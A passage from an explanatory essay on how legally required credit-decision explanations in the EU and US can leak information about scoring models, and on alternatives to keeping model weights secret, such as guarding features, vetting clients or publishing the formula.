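That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, and for a linear model a single exact counterfactual can reveal the whole decision boundary. But the court didn't require the nearest change or exact numbers. A lender could explain that two fewer missed payments would have changed the decision, which is useful to the applicant and gives an attacker much less information. Each person is also entitled only to an explanation of their own case, so a competitor would have to collect explanations from many applicants.

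The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the applicant's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy case by case. A company therefore can't refuse just by calling its model a trade secret, but it doesn't automatically have to give the applicant the model's weights.

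US rules require less detail. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be a sufficient reason.

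The commentary also describes ways to select the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the averages in the example model are 0.5 for x1 and 0.25 for x2, and an applicant has the values (-1, 1). Compared with the average, x1 lowers the score by 3 and x2 lowers it by 0.75, so the lender would list x1 first. Someone who knows the averages learns from this order only that 1.5 times the weight of x1 is larger than 0.75 times the weight of x2, ignoring signs, which is an inequality rather than an equation.

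If a lender rejects an applicant based on a credit score from an outside company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Each disclosed score can give one equation in the model's parameters, but consumers can't choose their credit histories, and the scoring company may transform the data in ways they can't see.

### Alternatives to keeping the weights secret

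An owner can guard the data and the calculations that produce the features instead of the weights. Suppose x1 in the example model is an index of financial stability that a bank computes from two years of account transactions. A thief who learns that its weight is 2 still can't score a new applicant without the index. The bank can also keep retraining on new data, while the stolen weights gradually become outdated.

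This works best if the owner holds data that customers can't get elsewhere, as a bank does with its borrowers' accounts. If customers supply the raw data, they can train a copy on the service's answers without knowing how it computes the index. They can also recover a simple calculation with line searches, as in the attack on Amazon. A complicated index may give more protection, but it makes decisions harder for the bank to explain to applicants and supervisors.

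A second option is to serve only vetted clients. An owner who knows its clients can hold them to a contract, check their premises or records, and make it much harder for them to collude through false accounts. The owner can also charge more per prediction, although a high price gives clients a stronger reason to copy the model. This approach suits vendors who sell credit models to a few banks, but not a service for thousands of small businesses, because checking each one may cost more than it pays in fees. Even a vetted client receives enough predictions to copy the model, so it can still be stolen through one dishonest employee or careless subcontractor.

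The third option is to publish the formula and earn money from data, updates or support. The owner no longer has to degrade answers or investigate customers, and outsiders can check the model for errors and unfair treatment. Applicants can calculate how a change in their circumstances would affect their score. A lender would still have to explain a complex formula in understandable terms under the EU ruling.

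Publishing the formula is hard to reverse, and it lets competitors use the formula without paying to develop it. It also helps people manipulate their scores. Whether that is harmful depends on what they change. An applicant who pays off a debt to get a better score may have become a safer borrower, but one who invents a higher income has not. Publishing is therefore more reasonable for a scorecard based on verified records than for a fraud filter, whose users include people trying to evade it. An owner who wants outside scrutiny without these risks can show the formula to a regulator or an auditor bound by confidentiality.
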